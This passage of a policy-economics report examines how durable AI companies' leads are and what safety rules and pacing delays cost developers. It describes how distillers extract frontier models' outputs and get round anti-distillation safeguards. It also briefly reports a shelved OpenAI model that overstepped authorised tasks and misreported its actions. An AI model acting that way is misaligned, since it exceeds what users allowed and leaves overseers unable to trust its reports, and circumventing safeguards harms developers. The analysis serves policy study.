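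Sutton's account of quality spending fits these developments well, because buyers largely agree on which model is better and few companies can match the leaders' spending. Korinek and Vipra also expect economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration. But under Sutton's theory the leaders can still overtake one another, as leading AI companies have done.

### How knowledge gets out

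Distillation is the most direct way for a leader's advantage to pass to its followers. The follower sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, then trains on the answers and on any reasoning or actions it can see. It starts from examples that already work, without repeating the expensive trial and error the leader needed to find out which approaches do. Programming suits this method especially well because the follower can run each piece of code and discard whatever fails.

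These efforts have become large, according to ChinaTalk. In February, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges that it attributed to Chinese developers, about 13 million of them from a coding-focused campaign by the company MiniMax. In September, it reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation removes about half of the lead that American developers would otherwise have over Chinese ones from their greater computing power.

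Leading companies can make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious usage. Anthropic says early evidence points to a 90–99 percent cut in the data distillers collect. OpenAI hired testers to extract hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Anthropic has said that attackers will still find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. A coding model's actions also remain visible, because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine.

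Google lost its lead by publishing its research. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI was the first company to bet heavily on transformer-based language models, and Korinek and Vipra write that the models' rapid rise surprised both of Google's AI laboratories. Companies have since become more secretive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that publishing it might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

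People carry knowledge with them when they change companies, even if the companies publish nothing. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by March 2024 it had briefly reached first place on the LMSYS leaderboard. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023, and its model was among the top three within 17 months. Suppliers also spread knowledge. Leading developers pay high prices for new datasets and simulated training tasks, which the sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later. ASML may spread knowledge in much the same way by selling lithography machines to TSMC's competitors.

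Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lower the cost of entry further. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built on such models, and Evans cited its total cost of around $1.6 billion as proof that newcomers could still catch up. Companies that are behind have good reason to give models away. Meta was behind when it released its first Llama model in 2023 and could not have charged much for it. Because it made its money from advertising, it lost nothing by letting others use the model for free. Leaders that sell access to their models then have to compete with a free product.

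Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a rare hint of how quickly a lead erodes. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and in October he wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post that Tech Trenches quotes in *Same Song, New Ticker*. He had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, but he still put the lead at months rather than years.

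### Less computing for the same result

Better methods steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that this reduction is about sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, ranging from roughly threefold to fourfold a year.

The difference matters a great deal after a year or two. Suppose a model takes $1 billion of computing to train today:

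| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million |
| Sixfold | $167 million | $28 million |

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives figures that bear this out. He writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically assumed. In a post cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes the training that follows the first and largest stage. A commenter on the Shortform adds that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have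 used more.

By a rough calculation, 10^26 operations would cost little compared with what the industry spends. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At September's rental price of $2.75 an hour, they would cost about $190 million, or roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue. Most of the industry's money must go elsewhere, chiefly to failed runs, experiments and serving customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* includes an estimate that serving customers takes 44 percent of OpenAI's computing.

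More computing in pretraining, the first stage of training, does not guarantee a better model either. In this stage a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its success by its loss, where lower is better. In the later stage of reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's article, reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the index, against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different data.

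As the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls, a follower can match earlier frontier models at lower cost. This doesn't necessarily help it catch up with the leader, which can use the same improvements on a larger scale. If both become six times as efficient, a leader with ten times the follower's computing keeps that tenfold advantage. The follower narrows the gap only when it gets improvements that the leader paid to discover, or when extra computing brings the leader smaller and smaller benefits.

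Some improvements favour the leader. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past advances saved more computing in large training runs than in small ones. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). If so, computing has already helped at least one developer build knowledge that others lack.

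### Can automated research make a small lead compound?

The best argument that a lead in AI will last, when leads in older industries did not, is that an AI model, unlike an aircraft, can do some of the research for its successor. The company with the best model would develop the next one sooner, and that model would speed up its research further.

METR spent 11 weeks looking for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own development, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and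 saw no major bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in 2026, up from almost none at the start of the year, and more than 30,000 AI agents were at work there at any one time (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Three of the models that METR examined finished training between July and October and remained unreleased, so competitors could not rent or distil them.

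A simple example shows what acceleration does to a lead. Suppose the leader's speed doubles every year, and a follower goes through exactly the same stages six months later. Measure progress in months of work at the leader's present speed:

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Follower's speed | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Follower's delay | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
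| Difference in ability | 5 months of progress | 10 months of progress | 20 months of progress |

The follower is never more than six months late, yet the difference in ability quadruples in two years. This supports the fear of falling even slightly behind if having much better AI than a rival at a particular moment is what matters, as it might be in war or cyberattack. But if it matters more when each side gets a given ability, the leader's advantage hasn't grown. To make it last, the leader would have to use its six months to do something the follower couldn't undo later, such as buying up the supply of chips.

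The delay would grow if the leader kept its best models private and used them to discover methods that never leaked. It would shrink if the leader sold those models, since the follower's researchers could then use them too. Research may also stop accelerating if each discovery is harder than the last or if researchers have to wait for large experiments. Adding more AI researchers would then help less and less, and the lead would return to an ordinary size.

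The evidence is too thin to decide between these possibilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real research. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's measured progress only doubled. Either the employees overrated the help or something else is holding the work back. McCandlish accepts METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

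OpenAI may be speeding up as well as Anthropic. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, though its models' abilities have not accelerated to match. If several developers automate their research at about the same time, they may all pull ahead of everyone else, with none of them gaining a lead over the others.

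### The case for coming second

If models remain close substitutes, a country might do better to let others pay to build them. *The smart second mover*, a post by Saa-Requejo and a co-author, recommends this strategy to Europe. It argues that Europe would probably fail to catch up in building models because it has expensive energy, slow planning procedures and few large technology companies. But Europe also has a huge market and strong manufacturers, carmakers and drug companies that could use AI well. The post compares Europe's position with that of Germany and the United States in the nineteenth century, when Britain was ahead in industry.

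Under the proposal, European companies would adopt AI quickly, with help from tax incentives and pooled industrial and medical data. The European Union would also use access to its market as leverage to keep the supply of models competitive. Developers would have to offer standard interfaces and let customers take their data elsewhere, and they could not demand exclusive contracts. These rules would be based on an EU law that made banks open their systems to outside payment companies.

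The post's argument is weakest in assuming that models will stay interchangeable. The post gives the example of mobile phones, where Apple and Google control the operating systems and collect much of the profit. Spotify and SAP still built large businesses on top, which shows that some firms can prosper on platforms they don't control, but not that a whole continent can. If automated research gave one or two developers a large and growing advantage, Europe would have little power to make them compete. A developer could also keep its best model for its own use.

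The same post recommends that Europe remove parts of its AI Act and review products after release instead of approving them beforehand. Someone can therefore reject the claim that early scale brings a lasting lead and still oppose safety rules, arguing that they slow the use of AI.

### AI beside chipmaking and aircraft

| Property | Chipmaking | Large aircraft | AI data centres | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
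| Cost of competing | About $20 billion for one leading plant | Billions of dollars for each design | $135–220 billion in 2026 at each of the four largest spenders | Billions of dollars, mostly for computing |
| How long an investment stays competitive | A few years for each process | About 20 years | Chips earn half their cash in two years; buildings last much longer | Often months |
| What a firm can recover if it leaves | Little | Little | A good deal while chips are scarce | Little, beyond any chips it owns |
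| Benefit of experience | Large, and much of it carries over to the next process | Large, but it fades when orders fall | Little evidence | Possibly large, if AI takes over research |
| How easily rivals learn | Partly, through suppliers and customers | Slowly | They can buy the same chips, if supplies and export rules allow | Easily, through distillation, staff moves and open models |
| Customers' cost of switching | High, because a design takes years to move | High, with long queues for delivery | Moderate to high | Usually lower |
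| Leading firms | One in contract manufacturing | Two | Several, with new entrants | Several, in changing order |

The comparison with aircraft is the weakest because an aircraft maker may wait twenty years for another round of competition, while model developers get one every few months. A developer that loses one round can still win the next if it has the money and the researchers.

Like chip factories, data centres are expensive, but a latecomer with enough money can buy much of what the leader has. In chipmaking, by contrast, TSMC's rivals can buy the same machines and still fail to match its yields. Data centre owners' best protection is the current shortage of chips, which new factories should eventually ease.

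Model development is more like the memory chip industry, where each generation gave newcomers another chance. Samsung still led for several generations by reinvesting its profits, and a developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can try to do the same. But if AI models come to do most of the work of inventing their replacements, which memory chips could not help with, the history of memory chips will be a poor guide to how long a lead in AI can last.

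## What safety rules cost AI developers and who bears the cost

Opponents of slowing AI assume that safety rules cost enough to change who leads. A developer's compliance cost is the money, staff, compute and time it spends to meet a rule. Some of this cost is fixed. Writing a safety policy and running required tests, for example, cost a small company about as much as a large one. The developer may also have to move researchers and chips from improving models to making them safe, delay training or selling a model, or abandon a finished one.

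The laws in force in late 2026 mostly require a fixed amount of work, which is probably the cheapest kind of requirement. Waiting can cost much more, and so far Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly done it voluntarily.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 training operations | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, keep them secure, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
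| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Models above 10^26 training operations, with the fullest duties for developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety policy and a report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Publish a safety policy, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
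| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Companies that signed it | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | None, because it is voluntary |

The two state laws mainly require disclosure, and neither makes a developer get approval before releasing a model. The European Commission has more power, since it can require a company to withdraw a model from the market. Under the Accord, six companies have agreed to put their safety teams and auditors in place by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

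Anthropic supported the state laws partly because they required little. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls the company's fear that detailed rules written too early would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for stronger rules, modelled on the FAA's for aircraft. Independent testers would have to examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

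### The price of testing and paperwork

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a company selling a "high-risk" system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000–7,500 on having the system checked, together roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. High-risk systems are products for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The estimate does not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which were added later.

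In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander roughly estimated the cost of safety testing for frontier models. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work, because a large company pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would be at most 0.1 percent of the total. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to demand next.

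The training cost in this calculation now looks much too high. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic imply that the computing for most Claude models released in 2026 would have cost less than about $190 million per model at rental prices. Testing at $25 million would add 13 percent to a training run of that size. But a testing team can examine several models a year, and the final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, so it took in $25 million about every three hours and ten times that in less than a day and a half. Alexander's conclusion that the direct cost is small therefore holds up better than his percentage.

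Under a recent contract, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an outside evaluator, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, eight times Alexander's allowance for testing but only about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Rohit Krishnan agrees with much of Alexander's essay but disputes how he measured the cost. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company can't keep safety work separate from its other work. Evaluators ask questions, engineers wait for answers, and each round of improvement takes longer. He compares this with Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but, he thinks, slows the business by far more than 2.5 percent.

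Krishnan doesn't quantify the slowdown, and he accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. Alexander's tenfold increase was also meant to cover this kind of friction, although it rests on a few informal conversations. Neither has measured how much a safety rule slows a developer. Such a measurement would have to exclude what the company would do anyway, and Krishnan notes that the leading developers already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring.

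Krishnan also worries that rules rarely stay small. He cites financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the September 2001 attacks, where sensible precautions led to large bureaucracies that kept growing. Alexander draws the opposite lesson from the same attacks, arguing that governments overreact after a disaster, so a modest rule that makes a disaster less likely may save the industry from much harsher rules.

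Some AI rules put most of their costs on the organisations that use AI rather than on developers. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander expects such duties to hold back AI more than safety tests do, because thousands of small organisations would have to meet them and some would decide not to use AI. He also considers these duties a greater threat than safety tests to America's position, since he expects China to compete mainly in applying AI.

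### Researchers and chips moved to safety

Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Anthropic would have paid these engineers in any case, so it mainly gives up the research they would otherwise have done.

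A developer can move a good part of its computing to safety and fall back only a fraction of a step in capability because, as ChinaTalk points out, each further step takes several times as much computing as the one before. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing with one to two years of progress. At that rate, a developer that moved a fifth of its computing to safety would fall five to ten weeks behind where it would have been, and one that moved 2 percent would fall three to six days behind.

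Some of this work also protects or improves the product. Stronger security makes a model harder for rivals to steal, and Alexander gives this as one reason safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead of China. Krishnan regards much AI safety work as ordinary engineering, because customers want a model that does what they ask and accurately reports what it did. A developer that skipped this work to save money would have a worse product.

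### Waiting, and giving up a finished model

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, affects only pretraining. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

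Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account of the delay because, as Tech Trenches observes, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal trouble. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

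Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt, and the company decides which projects qualify. Amodei wants a law requiring all American frontier developers to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could make much longer.

Developers can lose more by withholding a finished model, because they have already paid for it. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in keeping to the tasks users had authorised and in telling them what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Free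 Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. A week earlier, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools.

OpenAI hasn't said what the decision cost. OpenAI had to pay for training whether or not it released the model, so the loss is the profit the model would have made before a replacement was ready. If a model would have added $500 million a month in revenue and its replacement came a month and a half late, the developer would lose $750 million in sales but save the cost of serving those customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so its customers probably did not wait much longer than a month and a half. The company may also have avoided some losses, since an AI agent that exceeds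 its instructions can do expensive damage.

Some American politicians would permanently ban certain models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban would cost developers all the profit they expect from these systems, so estimates based on testing budgets would not apply.

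### Why six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much these measures would delay AI itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. Waits before using new models in research have a much larger effect:

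| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are also medians, and the range of possible outcomes is wide. The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

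Postponing a training run may set a developer back by less than the length of the delay, because its other work continues. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and it can use the idle chips for experiments or to serve customers. It can also keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning, and the recent Claude Sonnet models suggest that progress doesn't always require better pretraining.

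The postponed run can use better methods when it starts. Suppose a run would have taken 13 weeks, and the computing needed for a given result falls sixfold a year. After a six-week delay, the same result takes about 19 percent less computing, so the run lasts 10.6 weeks and finishes only 3.6 weeks late. With a threefold yearly gain, it finishes about four and a half weeks late. Both figures assume research continues at its usual pace. That is optimistic, because the company has just moved more than 100 people away from research.

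A wait before *using* a new model in research has a different effect. The developer carries on with its old model in the meantime, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given it. If the wait lasts W days and the new model would make research s times as fast, then:

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
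|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 13 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 38 days |
| Four times as fast | 11 days | 56 days |

The wait therefore sets developers back only slightly while AI contributes little to research, and more as its contribution grows. The delay also recurs with every new model. This is probably why Lifland's estimates are larger for the automation of white-collar work, which comes later, after more models have been delayed.

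Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days are less contradictory than they look, because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between competing companies, while the AI Futures Project was estimating when dangerous AI arrives. If the estimate is right, it weakens both the objection to this kind of delay and the case for it, since a postponement that barely slows AI gives up very little of a lead but also gives society hardly any extra time. The main benefit would be time for Anthropic to improve its security and alignment methods before it trains that particular model.

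Customers bear part of the burden of any delay because they get better models later. A developer that holds back a product may also lose sales to a competitor. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue if they wait longer to release models, but doubts that this revenue would necessarily go to Chinese developers.

### Small developers and size thresholds

A fixed cost weighs most on whoever has the fewest sales to spread it over. Suppose a law requires tests and reports that cost every developer $20 million a year, and compare that with a law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue:

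| Developer's yearly revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |

The exemption probably keeps the smallest company in business. The heaviest burden then falls on the medium-sized company, which still pays 20 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader. The exemption also discourages growth near the limit, because a company whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would spend the entire $20 million increase on complying with the law. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by phasing in the duties or by giving smaller developers a cheaper set of tests.

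SB 53 applies its fullest duties only to companies above a revenue threshold of this kind. The newsletter post *AI #179 Part 2* describes a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, that would go further and require licences, but only from companies with very large revenues and AI budgets. Defenders of open-weight models still object that a regulator could lower these thresholds later. The bill would also permanently override state laws on the same subject.

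Revenue is an imperfect guide to danger, because a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing could build a frontier model and stay under the revenue threshold. Lawmakers therefore also set thresholds for the computing used to train a model, but these soon go out of date as methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations a year later using only 1.7 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below it. California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions, and they already seem to need one. Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 will last somewhat longer, but it covers more companies.

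### Whether pacing would create a cartel

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. In their 1983 paper *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman added that a firm can profit from a cost it has to pay itself, as long as the cost hurts its rivals more.

The two developers from the start of the report, with ten million and one million customers, show how this could happen. Each customer brings in $180 a year above the cost of serving them. Suppose the small developer has only $5 million a year left after its other expenses, and a new law requires each developer to run a test costing $10 million a year. The small developer would lose $5 million a year and close. If half of its customers moved to the large developer, they would bring in $90 million a year, nine times what the large developer pays for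 its test. If the law exempted the small developer, the large one would still pay $10 million a year but wouldn't gain those customers.

David Sacks made this kind of accusation well before the dispute over pacing, saying in October 2025 that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that the company's leaders "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about the technology.

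Even when its advocates are sincere, a rule can enrich the companies that lobby for it. The American Conservative compares the supporters of pacing to "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983 to describe support for laws against Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because legal sellers had to stop for the day.

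The magazine also charges that pacing would let the leading companies spend less. Each now invests heavily for fear that the others will overtake it. If two equal competitors each spend $10 billion a year on research and agree to halve that spending, neither falls behind and each saves $5 billion a year, but their customers wait longer for better models. The magazine compares this with the 1930s, when the American government let industries write common codes that limited competition. It adds that an agreement with China could restrain the cheap Chinese open models that compete with American ones.

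This second charge is harder to answer than the one about small developers. A size threshold can spare newcomers the paperwork, but the leaders could still benefit from a truce. Still, a limit that binds only the most advanced companies gives the others a chance to catch up, which a cartel would normally try to prevent. The leaders would gain most if the law also kept others from reaching the frontier, for example through a licence that few could get.

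Anthropic's conduct fits the accusation only in part. The company has accepted delays that its competitors did not have to match, and Amodei writes that it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also opposes letting companies use compliance with a new AI law as a defense against lawsuits, though that protection would be valuable to a company with many customers. But a law requiring what Anthropic already does would cost it less than it would cost its competitors.

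Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic, but he wants more government control, whereas Sacks wants less. Karpf's main concern is that the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each company will depend on the company if it pays them well, and will eventually apply for jobs there if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn. He compares them to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors, he notes, have influence because the government sends them and can impose fines. The evaluators' lack of independence would remain a problem even if the law did no harm to small competitors.

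### What companies may agree among themselves

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, and companies can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. But an agreement among competitors to slow down is legally risky in the United States, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the clearest cases, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering whether they had any benefits.

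A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an American society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful, and that they should take such arguments to Congress.

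Authorities have also acted against agreements over the pace of technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be holding back a more dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but a court would still see competitors agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

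The companies have more freedom to share safety research or write common testing standards. Courts usually judge this kind of cooperation by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Critics see the request as evidence that a cartel is forming, but without some form of permission, careful companies may avoid even discussions that would benefit the public. A law that set the pace for everyone would make a private agreement unnecessary.

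### Whether buyers pay for safety

A developer can recover some of the cost of safety if customers will pay more for a safer model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a market in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, using the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency can pay for further training of its own before they all compete for customers.

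More safety training reduces accidents, but with diminishing returns. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

cost = a + b / n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the effective amount of safety data and b sets how expensive accidents are. If β is 0.5, halving the cost of accidents takes four times as much data.

The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits. Suppose an agency spends $5 million on a safer chatbot and gains $7 million in return, but $4 million of that comes from customers it takes from the other agencies. The agency is $2 million better off, while the agencies together are $2 million worse off.

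The developer may spend too little because it shares the benefits of its work with its customers. For example, extra training might cost $6 million and raise the customers' profits by $10 million. If bargaining lets the developer collect only half of that gain in higher fees, it would lose $1 million, so it would not do the training. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum level of safety raises investment whether it applies to the developer or to its customers. But a strict minimum reduces profits and could slow the adoption of AI, or even drive the developer out of the market.

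The model covers everyday failures and explicitly excludes catastrophes, against which markets probably provide much less protection. A travel agency notices when its chatbot embarrasses it, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that a company can't pay for damage beyond the value of its assets. If a company worth $300 billion caused $1 trillion of harm, other people would bear most of the loss, so the company has too little reason to guard against it. Trout also expects developers to do too little safety research, because its costs come early and competitors can use the results. He recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes and works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

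Amodei believes the market for talent rewards safety more reliably than customers do. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this, and that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. His evidence comes from people who had already chosen Anthropic, and some of them may have told their new employer what it wanted to hear.

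Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning its delay became news, according to Tech Trenches. But index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors value safety or simply expected the delay to cost the company almost nothing.

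## What regulation did to leadership in other industries

AI safety laws are too recent for anyone to tell whether strict rules move the industry elsewhere. Governments have regulated pollution, nuclear power, medicines and personal data for much longer, and economists have tried to measure the effects on production, investment and innovation. The results differ a good deal between industries, partly because some rules, such as aviation certification, apply to any product sold in a market, wherever it was made, while others apply only to producers in a particular place.

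### Pollution rules and factories

According to the pollution-haven hypothesis, stricter environmental rules raise costs and so push polluting production towards places with weaker rules. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 made it possible to test this within one country, because counties that exceeded federal limits on a pollutant, called nonattainment counties, had to regulate plants that emitted it more strictly than other counties did.

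*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) uses 1.75 million observations of individual plants to compare the growth of polluting plants in counties with strict and lenient regulation, controlling for anything that affected a whole county or a whole industry. Between 1972 and 1987, strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to lenient ones, or 3.4 percent of American manufacturing employment.

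The national job loss was probably smaller than Greenstone's estimate, because his method can't separate jobs that moved from jobs that disappeared. If a company moves 100 jobs from a strict county to a lenient one, the employment gap between the two counties widens by 200, although national employment is unchanged.

His study also inferred which counties were strict before 1978 from their pollution readings. *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the official designations instead. In 1972 the government classified whole regions, which put 2,069 of some 3,100 counties out of compliance for airborne particles. This had no significant effect on air quality or the share of jobs in polluting industries up to 1976. In 1978 the government began to classify each county separately, and the number out of compliance fell to 433. Those counties lost about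 500,000 jobs relative to the rest over the next ten years.

A rule that covers most of the country leaves few places with looser rules to move to, which may explain part of the difference. But Congress had also tightened the rules in 1977, requiring a large new plant in a nonattainment county to match the lowest emission rate achieved anywhere and offset its remaining emissions, often by paying existing plants to cut theirs. Cropper and colleagues can't say how much each change mattered.

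Requirements like these can protect established firms. Matthew Kahn found in 1997 that plants in counties that violated federal air quality standards grew more slowly than others but were less likely to close, perhaps because the rules kept new competitors out. Stephen Ryan found in 2012 that tighter air pollution rules left the running costs of American cement plants unchanged but added $5–10 million to the cost of building a new one.

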